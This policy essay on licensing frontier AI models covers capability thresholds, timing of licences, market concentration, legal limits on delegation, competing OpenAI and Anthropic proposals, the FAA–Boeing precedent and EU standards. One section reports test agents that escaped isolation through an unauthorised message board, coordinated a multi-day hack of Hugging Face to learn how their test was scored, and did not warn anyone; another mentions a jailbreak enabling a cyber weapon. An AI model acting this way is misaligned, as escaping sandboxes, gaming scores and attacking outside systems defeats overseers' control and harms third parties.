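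*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree means the same amount of heat. Ten more points on a benchmark may be a small improvement or a huge one. This is a serious objection to a rule such as "no model may be more than 10% better than last year's". It matters less for a licensing threshold, which only has to separate models that need a licence from those that do not.

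In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a different measure, perplexity. It describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. A regulator that had set its limit by extrapolating from the earlier trend would have expected models to take years to reach it.

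Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity also leaves out what a model learns through reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers train models to write code and solve problems. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining result but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on that index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. A developer held to a perplexity limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that it would have an incentive to do so.

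In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support limits on pre-training perplexity as one part of a wider system, but point out that developers could game them. They say someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives a very low probability to text that then appears, so this model would score poorly on ordinary English and could stay within the limit.

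Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI tested its models on text from its own codebase, which other developers do not have. If perplexity became part of a licensing rule, a standards body would need to choose common test text, and public testers would have to keep it secret from every developer. The licensing agency would decide what result required a licence, as it would for any other benchmark. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), acknowledged that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Reporting them confidentially to the regulator would avoid that.

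### Revenue and intended use

Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to what its model can do. A laboratory funded by investors may have a very capable model and no sales, while a retailer with billions in revenue may have only a harmless chatbot. A developer could also reduce its own revenue by moving a model into a subsidiary, letting a partner collect the income, or giving the model away. The law should therefore count the revenue of the whole corporate group.

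Revenue works better for deciding how much a licence holder pays than for deciding who needs a licence. Anthropic's proposal for federal legislation uses revenue alongside compute. The legislature should set any revenue threshold, because the threshold determines who bears the cost of regulation. Financial auditors or the tax authority could check the figures.

A rule based on intended use might require a licence for a model sold for diagnosing cancer but not for the same model sold for writing advertisements. Regulators who already know a field could set the rules for it. IBM favoured something similar in 2023, when it urged the White House to make "every agency" an AI agency, according to Axios. The company warned that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" for the many businesses that supply and build on AI, and would not keep up with changing knowledge of the risks. Google also preferred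 to rely on existing agencies.

Licensing systems by their intended use suits specialised products. But the developer of a general-purpose model can describe only harmless uses, and customers can ignore the description. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes open models, told Axios that the company could not know exactly how the wider community would use them. The rule would also miss some of the most serious dangers, because no developer would list hacking another company as an intended use.

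The measures work better together. The regulator could require any developer planning to exceed a compute threshold to give notice and submit the finished model for testing. The model would need a licence if the tests found dangerous capabilities, and regulators in medicine or finance could add conditions for particular uses. The compute threshold could be fairly low, since developers that crossed it would face a test but not necessarily the full cost of a licence.

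### Training, internal use or release

The law must also specify when a developer needs a licence. Many companies use a model internally for weeks or months before offering it to customers, so internal use could require a separate licence.

| Permission needed before | What the licensor would know | Harm it could prevent | Who would bear most of the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Planned compute, data and security | Theft or accidents during training | New firms, which would need permission before they had anything to sell |
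| Internal use | Results of early tests | Break-ins by models under test, and poorly supervised AI research | Large laboratories, which run the most AI agents |
| Release | Results of full testing | Misuse by customers | Everyone who sells or publishes a covered model |

In July 2026 an OpenAI test showed why requiring a licence only at release can be too late. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, the company was testing thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, on secure computers without internet access. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate on a shared message board that nobody had authorised, and used it to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,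 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack lasted several days and that the agents' main motive appeared to be learning how the test was scored.

InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the incident and together pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. In at least 20 transcripts, an agent considered whether to join the attack or cheat in other ways. Three agents considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

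OpenAI was running a test, not serving customers, so a licence required only for release would not have applied. A regulator could have stopped the company from selling the model afterwards, but the agents would already have broken into Hugging Face.

A licence for internal use could have required live monitoring, a way to stop every agent at once and immediate reports of any escape. It still might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI thought its computers were isolated, and an inspector who only read its plans might have thought so too. The licensor would need to have specialists try to break out of the test environment, then let the company run a few agents before it runs thousands. Outside evaluators would need the same precautions, because they would be running the same dangerous models.

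Developers produce many versions of a model, and licensing each one before employees could use it would be slow. Licensing the laboratory and its safety procedures would be more practical, with a new approval for a large increase in capability or in the number of AI agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams. A licensor could require both the reports and the access.

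According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would place evaluators with employee-like access inside laboratories and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Both measures would have to apply before a model is released, because a company might never sell a powerful model and instead use it to build the next one.

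A training licence would apply earliest but be the hardest on newcomers. An established company can keep selling its current models while it waits for permission to train the next one, whereas a start-up might have nothing to sell and investors who will not wait. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by requiring full permission only for the largest training runs, and just notice and basic security for the rest.

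### The argument that licensing entrenches large firms

Critics argue that licensing would protect the companies it is supposed to control. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Compliance has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's budget.
2. Established companies have more influence over the rules.
3. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have no single operator who could hold a licence.
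4. Licensing would therefore remove competitors and make the remaining companies more powerful.

A fixed licence cost burdens small projects more than large ones, but how much this matters depends on the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, estimated that training Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, cost less than $1 million. It took 384 chips running for 60 days. A hypothetical $1 million licence would at least double the cost of a project like Falcon but add only 0.2% to the cost of a $500 million training run. Even with every chip at full speed, training Falcon would have used only about 6 × 10²³ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would not have covered it. If the threshold were lowered to 2.8 × 10²³ to account for two years of better methods, it could cover a project of that size.

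Narayanan and Kapoor called the lobbying for licensing a form of regulatory capture. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing in 2023, and Anthropic wrote the 2026 draft bill that Sacks criticised. But IBM objected to licensing and Google preferred regulation by existing agencies, so a rule that helped one established company might harm another. A company's self-interest is a reason to check its proposals carefully, but it does not prove them wrong.

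The third premise combines two problems. Meta is an identifiable company, so a licensor could require it to get a licence before publishing a Llama model. But withdrawing that licence later would not remove the copies that thousands of people may have already downloaded and altered. A licensor that cannot undo an approval has good reason to demand more evidence before giving it. Open-weight developers could then face more refusals than companies that keep their models on their own servers, even when the models are equally capable.

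As a compromise, the licensor could license a model's original publisher and exempt people who make small changes. For the most capable models, it could first allow access only through the developer's servers, then permit downloads after a period without serious incidents. Anyone who added a large amount of training or a dangerous new capability would need a separate licence. Ordinary users would not have to apply, though the scheme would not stop people who ignored the law.

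Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that market concentration is a safety problem. If thousands of apps depend on one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them. They would rather have a diverse group of companies, academics and non-profit organisations develop and evaluate advanced models. They think licensing would delay the spread of a given capability by a few years at most, because training costs keep falling. Even that delay could be worthwhile if people used it to prepare defences.

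Radio licensing offers some evidence from another industry. Tom Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he wrote that commercial licences had created near-monopolies, and that their holders turned economic power into political power. Broadcasters gradually got rid of many of the obligations meant to promote competition and a diversity of voices.

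This is a former regulator's testimony, and it does not measure how many companies would have entered the market without licensing. The comparison with broadcast licensing is also imperfect. The FCC must limit the number of licences because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, whereas an AI regulator could license every developer that met the standard. Wheeler's account is more useful as a warning about what happens after companies get their licences. His comparison with pirate radio is closer to the problem of open models. The FCC once shut down a station consisting of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and people could run unlicensed AI with similarly ordinary equipment.

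*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, describes an industry that was already concentrated without licensing. Nvidia had 80% to 95% of the market for the graphics chips used in AI, and three companies dominated cloud computing. Open models did not end reliance on these companies, because their users still needed chips and servers. Licensing could make concentration worse, but leaving AI unlicensed would not make the market competitive.

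### Keeping the market open

The simplest way to spare small developers the fixed costs of licensing is to exempt those below a threshold. Senator Josh Hawley, who supported licensing, told Axios in 2023 that a system only large corporations could comply with would defeat its purpose. But a developer that would face the whole cost on reaching the threshold may prefer to stay just below it. Requiring notice and tests before requiring a full licence would make the increase in cost more gradual. Eligibility for the exemption, like a revenue threshold, should be based on the whole corporate group.

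Public testing facilities would reduce the cost of proving that a model is safe. Brooks wanted more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways of measuring AI risk. If a public laboratory ran the required tests for free, small developers would no longer have to buy them, although they would still pay for security and staff. Queues could still put small developers at a disadvantage, because a start-up with one product suffers more from a six-month wait than Google does. The laboratory could reserve some testing slots for small developers and publish its waiting times.

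The regulator could charge fees in proportion to revenue. Suppose a licensing system costs $100 million a year and its licence holders have combined revenue of $100 billion. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would cover the cost. A company with revenue of $50 billion would pay $50 million, and one with revenue of $100 million would pay $100,000. But if the regulator kept the fees, the larger company would provide half of its budget, which might make officials reluctant to suspend that company's licence. The fees should therefore go to the treasury, and the legislature should set the regulator's budget separately.

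Before thresholds and tests took effect, a competition authority could estimate how many companies each option would cover, what compliance would cost them, and whether a particular firm would gain. Afterwards it could compare approval rates and waiting times for large and small applicants. These figures would understate the barriers to small developers if some gave up before applying, so the authority would also need to count abandoned applications and interview companies that had decided not to apply.

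Some obstacles to competition lie outside the licensing system. A start-up could pass every safety test and still fail because it could not rent enough chips. *An Antimonopoly Approach* argues that antitrust cases alone are too slow and narrow to deal with such obstacles, and recommends rules set in advance, such as publicly provided computing and equal access to essential services. The competition authority could require cloud companies to serve rival developers on the same terms as their own AI divisions.

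## Deciding what the state must keep and what it may delegate

A licence works only if somebody can enforce a refusal. A government can order a company to hand over a model for testing, prosecute executives who lie about the results, and bar a product from its market. A standards body or a university board has none of these powers, and a developer can ignore its decision unless a law makes certification compulsory. Such a law gives a private certifier public power, and courts in the United States and the European Union limit how much such power a private body may hold.

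There is also a democratic reason for governments to keep some decisions. Deciding how much risk of a serious accident to accept in return for better medicines or cheaper software means choosing between people's interests. Voters can remove politicians who make that choice, but not the members of a standards committee. A government can reasonably delegate technical work, such as measuring how well a model writes malware, to whoever does it best.

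### American limits on private regulators

Under the US private nondelegation doctrine, private organisations may help a government agency regulate but may not regulate in its place. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of most miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court struck the scheme down, objecting that it let some companies impose rules on their competitors.

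Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority and the commission set the prices.

Courts still decide which powers the state must keep and which it may delegate. FINRA is a private body that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have taken effect at once and put Alpine out of business, so a later review might have come too late. The court let the rest of the disciplinary case go ahead.

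The Supreme Court was more permissive in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private non-profit corporation estimates how much money the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set what telecommunications companies pay into it. Challengers objected that the commission usually accepted the corporation's figures. The Court upheld the arrangement six to three because the commission could revise the figures and made the final decision.

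Under these precedents, a standards body could draft the tests for AI models and a private laboratory could run them, as long as a government agency could reject the work of either. A law that let a private evaluator keep a model off the market on its own would be harder to defend. The Alpine ruling suggests that an agency would have to review the evaluator's refusal before it took effect, at least when it threatened to put the developer out of business. That ruling is preliminary and comes from one appeals court, so other courts could disagree.

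The doctrine does less to protect the public from a private evaluator that is too lenient. Companies bring these cases because a private body has refused them something or charged them money, and nobody is likely to sue over a wrongful approval. A licensing statute should therefore require the agency to review a private evaluator's approvals as well as its refusals.

### The Meroni doctrine in Europe

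European law also limits how much judgement a delegate may exercise. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme that subsidised imported scrap metal through a levy on steelmakers. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, challenged an order to pay. In 1958 the Community's Court of Justice annulled the order. It held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, under its supervision, but not wide discretion over policy. The delegate also had to meet the duties that bound the High Authority, such as giving reasons for its decisions.

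The Court of Justice of the European Union relaxed the rule somewhat in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to ban short selling in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because legislation set precise conditions for using it and courts could review each decision. But the agency was a public body, and a private one might not be given the same latitude.

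In a European licensing system, an evaluator could probably decide whether a model's score exceeded a published limit, but could not decide whether the model's benefits justified its risks. Many AI evaluations fall between these two, because testers have to judge how a weakness found in the laboratory would matter in the world. The safest arrangement would be for the evaluator to give that judgement as advice and the public licensor to make and explain the decision.

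### Whether licensing a model restricts free speech

A public licensor in the United States could still face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Opponents can argue that a model is software, that software can express ideas, and that nobody should need official permission to publish ideas. American courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and are very suspicious of it.

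*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses the closest precedent, a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export his encryption program. A federal district court treated the program as speech. The appeals court was willing to protect source code, which people write and read, but did not extend that protection to object code, which only a computer uses. The case never reached the Supreme Court and left no binding precedent.

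Model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, resemble object code more than source code, since nobody reads them to learn what their author thinks. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in AI and what people write with a model's help, but not the weights. They think licensing would probably survive even if a court treated models as speech, because courts allow some administrative prior restraints if the procedure is fair.

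In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a fair procedure required the censor to decide quickly and go to court to ban a film, and the court to rule promptly. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any regime for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is a sensible precaution, particularly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating those models.

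A licensor that must prove its case within weeks may have to license a model it suspects is dangerous, because the science of testing is immature. But the same requirement would make it harder for officials to refuse a licence because they disliked a model's political answers. The statute could also limit the grounds for refusal to what a model helps people do, such as break into a computer network or make a biological weapon.

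Mark and Scher expect more trouble from administrative law than from the First Amendment. Courts require clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, so licensing would need a new statute. Just Security similarly concluded that the administration could not lawfully have made the June executive order's review mandatory without statutory backing. Mark and Scher also warn that, even with a statute, the usual agency rulemaking process may be too slow to keep up with AI.

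### Two designs for a federal evaluator

In June 2026 two leading developers published designs for such a statute, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order. The proposal would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block the model. The developer would publish the findings, explain how it had responded, and decide for itself whether to release the model.

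Eight days later, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed letting an agency or a court restrict dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails to meet high safety standards.

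| | Anthropic's design | OpenAI's design |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers of the most capable models, with no threshold specified |
| Who evaluates | A qualified independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | CAISI before release, and private assessors certified by CAISI at intervals |
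| Who can stop a release | The agency or a court, depending on which option lawmakers choose | Only the developer |
| What happens if a required evaluation is missing | The agency may seek fines or a ban on releasing further models | The developer may release the model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline |
| What happens to state laws | They remain unless Congress passes an equally strong federal law | Congress overrides those that cover the same risks |

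*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is a provision-by-provision critique of OpenAI's blueprint of the same title. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that an evaluator without the power to refuse permission is in practice a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. The deadline weakens it further, since an understaffed CAISI would miss it and developers could then release their models unexamined. A House bill drafted at about the same time implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year, but CAISI would have to compete with AI companies' salaries for the few people who can do the work.

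OpenAI's design has some advantages. Customers, insurers and courts could use a published finding that a model was dangerous, even if CAISI could not enforce it. An evaluator that cannot refuse a licence is also less useful to a president who wants to punish a company. A deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides, which is one purpose of the *Freedman* rules. Congress could keep the deadline but let CAISI ask a court for more time when early results were worrying.

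Anthropic's framework is more powerful, though it would not create a licence in the strict sense. An aircraft needs a certificate before it carries passengers. Under the framework, a developer could release a model without permission, and the agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
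- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers several optional safeguards against abuse. One would make the agency sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself, and another would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk.

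The second safeguard could let a private evaluator prevent the state from restricting a dangerous model. Suppose an evaluator with good credentials and full access wrongly concluded that a model was safe, and the developer agreed. Even if government scientists had found a serious danger, the state could not act, because none of the four violations would have occurred. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency order a second evaluation, or run one itself, and take the result to court.

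Both companies also expect private assessors to do much of the work of assessing models. Khan questions whether the United States needs them with only about five frontier developers. Governments usually authorise private assessors because there are too many products for officials to examine, but officials might be able to examine every frontier model. A government team would also have easier access to classified information about weapons. Private assessors could become more useful if the number of models grew, but Congress would then have to stop developers from choosing the most lenient assessors. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random.

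### What happened when the FAA relied on Boeing

The FAA, which Amodei took as a model, delegates much of its own work. Since 2009 it has authorised Boeing to have some of the company's employees check aircraft designs on the agency's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 people in this programme. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate hearing in 2019 that doing all the certification work inside the agency would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

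The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge whether Boeing was testing it properly. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who were doing the FAA's work. In September 2020 the House transportation committee reported that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test but did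 not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

Not all the inquiries blamed delegation. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective overall, and advised the FAA to improve delegation and keep using it. Delegation had been part of American aviation for decades, during which flying became much safer. The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, and more government engineers would not have helped there.

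Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it and assign advisers whom those employees can contact directly. Companies that interfere with these employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS, and the FAA must examine the assumptions behind new critical features before delegating work on those features.

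The reform did not remove the pressure entirely. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the programme to reduce opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained. In 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and it did not begin sharing that job with Boeing again until September 2025. An AI regulator would need the same ability to take back work from an evaluator, so it would have to keep enough staff to do that work.

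The FAA could legally overrule Boeing throughout, so the arrangement would probably have satisfied the Supreme Court's test in *Adkins*. But officials cannot reject a judgement they do not know about. An AI licensor would therefore need the raw test results as well as the evaluator's conclusion, and should repeat some tests itself. Independent evaluators would depend less on a developer than Boeing's employees did on Boeing, though a developer that hired and paid them could still pressure them.

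AI also differs from aviation in ways that favour keeping more of the work within government. Most parts of a new airliner resemble parts that engineers already understand, whereas a new frontier model may have abilities that nobody expected. A rule against delegating novel features would therefore cover much of the important testing. Elwell's argument about cost is also weaker for five developers than for a whole aviation industry.

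### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

If government keeps the decisive powers, there is less danger that a company will approve its own model, but officials gain a way to favour one company over another. On 12 June 2026, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

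Officials believed that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

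No independent body settled this dispute. The Cato Institute (2026) noted that no expert-led evaluation had been reported as the basis for the decision. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. This does not prove that officials acted out of hostility, since they may have had unreleased evidence. But Anthropic had no published standard to hold them to.

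Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The Commerce Department used a procedure that lets it notify one company, confidentially and immediately, that a particular export requires a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether there was any export to license. The rules cover the release of technology to a foreigner, but a customer who queries Fable never receives the model's weights or source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. But the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

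The controls ended before the courts resolved the question. Commerce first allowed access for named organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls completely (Willison, 2026). The models had been unavailable to most customers for more than two weeks.

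### Licensing without a licensing law

On 26 June, while the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, as officials had asked. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

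The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events turned a voluntary review into de facto licensing. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order. The center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the libertarian Cato Institute also called the result a licensing system in disguise, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the executive order as creating an involuntary approval regime.

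The label describes the system's effect better than its legal status. Nobody had to hold a licence, and OpenAI could have ignored the request and challenged any order that followed, but few companies would do that with a new product ready for sale. The system therefore gave officials much of the power of a licensor without requiring them to publish criteria, give reasons or hear appeals. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis published in October, Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the government's unpublished review framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

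Secrecy makes it difficult to tell a safety decision from a political favour. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or delaying a model whose maker competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that under secret rules nobody outside the government would know if it had.

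Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, officials test the model before they accept the filing, and the company cannot launch the service until they do. Under technical guidance issued in 2024, companies are expected to prepare questions that a model should refuse to answer, including political ones. The model should refuse at least 95% of these and no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer.

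By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. China still had more than one AI company, but the government controlled the content their products could produce. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says this registration process became a licensing regime, and warns that an American administration could use its hold over AI companies' revenue to extract similar concessions. American developers have court protection that Chinese companies lack, but to use it they would have to be willing to sue the agency that decides whether to license their next model.

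### Limits on an emergency power

A government may still need to stop a model quickly. The Center for American Progress accepts this and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto. Anthropic's framework includes a similar option, in which an emergency restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

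Suppose the law had let the government suspend Fable for 14 days. Officials would have had to give Anthropic their reasons and then persuade a judge, in a closed hearing if the evidence was classified. The judge could have appointed experts to find out whether other public models could do the same. If they could, a rule requiring equal treatment would have obliged the government to restrict those models too or lift the order. Officials could still have acted on the first day, but a private conversation would not have been enough to keep the model off the market beyond the 14 days.

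This power would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which is another reason to require permission in advance for the most capable ones.

Congress would also have to apply the limits to every power that officials could use to stop a model. Otherwise an administration that disliked the new procedure could return to export controls or use its position as a customer. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that federal purchasing rules can impose the licensing requirement that the June order disclaims. A government may set safety conditions for the software it buys. But if a condition also governed a developer's sales to everyone else, and losing federal contracts would ruin the developer, the condition would work like a licence. The developer should then have the same right to reasons and an appeal.

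## Giving standards bodies their part

A licensing agency needs standards to check a model against. A legislature can require models to be secure, but engineers have to turn that requirement into tests that two laboratories would run the same way. Governments usually leave this work to standards bodies. Much of the expertise comes from employees of the regulated companies, who can therefore help write tests that their own products must pass.

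The European Union relies on long-established standards bodies to fill in the details of its AI Act. In the United States, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a new body in July 2026 that would both write and run the tests.

### How ISO and IEC write a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint subcommittee on AI, called SC 42. ISO and IEC are private institutions in which national delegations have equal votes, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). A standard normally goes through five steps:

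1. A member proposes it. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must agree, and in a large committee at least five must offer experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft. National standards bodies nominate the experts, and employers usually pay for their time.
3. The national delegations comment, and the group revises the draft until no important party has a serious objection left.
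4. The national members vote. At least two-thirds of the participating countries' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard and sell copies.

The voting rule makes it easier to block a standard than to pass one. If 40 participating countries voted, 11 could defeat a draft that the other 29 supported. Companies cannot vote, but a multinational can have employees in several national delegations.

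The whole process often takes about three years, and ISO and IEC typically revise a standard only every five years, although a committee can start sooner. They also wait for members to propose work, so a danger that no member wants to write about may never get a standard. Because they depend partly on sales, most of their standards are behind a paywall.

The best-known standard from SC 42 is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible for risks and how managers review them. Anthropic obtained certification under it in January 2025. The certificate concerns the company's procedures and is no evidence that any particular Claude model is safe. A licensor could therefore use it to check how a laboratory is run but would need other tests for the models.

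### How a voluntary standard gains legal force in Europe

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, bring together the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, works much as SC 42 does, and can adopt ISO and IEC standards where they fit. But the European Commission can start work on a standard by sending a formal request, and it pays part of the cost. In the final vote, larger countries' votes count for more. Every member must then adopt the approved standard as its national standard and withdraw any that conflicts with it.

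Companies can still ignore a European standard, but a rule called the presumption of conformity gives them a reason to follow it. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company that uses another method must show that its method satisfies the law.

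Suppose the law requires software that ranks job applicants to be suitably accurate, and a standard specifies how to measure accuracy. A developer that follows the standard can point to it if a regulator objects, while one that uses its own method has to defend the method as well as the result. Most companies will choose the standard, so its drafters have a good deal of influence over what the law means in practice.

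The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The second ruling is hard to reconcile with a system funded by selling standards.

Public authorities keep some control. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference, and a member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. An AI licensing law could copy this arrangement, which would help it stay within the legal limits on delegating power to private bodies.

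### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act does not license general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, so developers don't need permission to release them. Since August 2025, developers releasing new models have had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must notify the Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

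The Commission can intervene afterwards. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the European market. This arrangement is closer to Anthropic's proposed American framework than to a licence.

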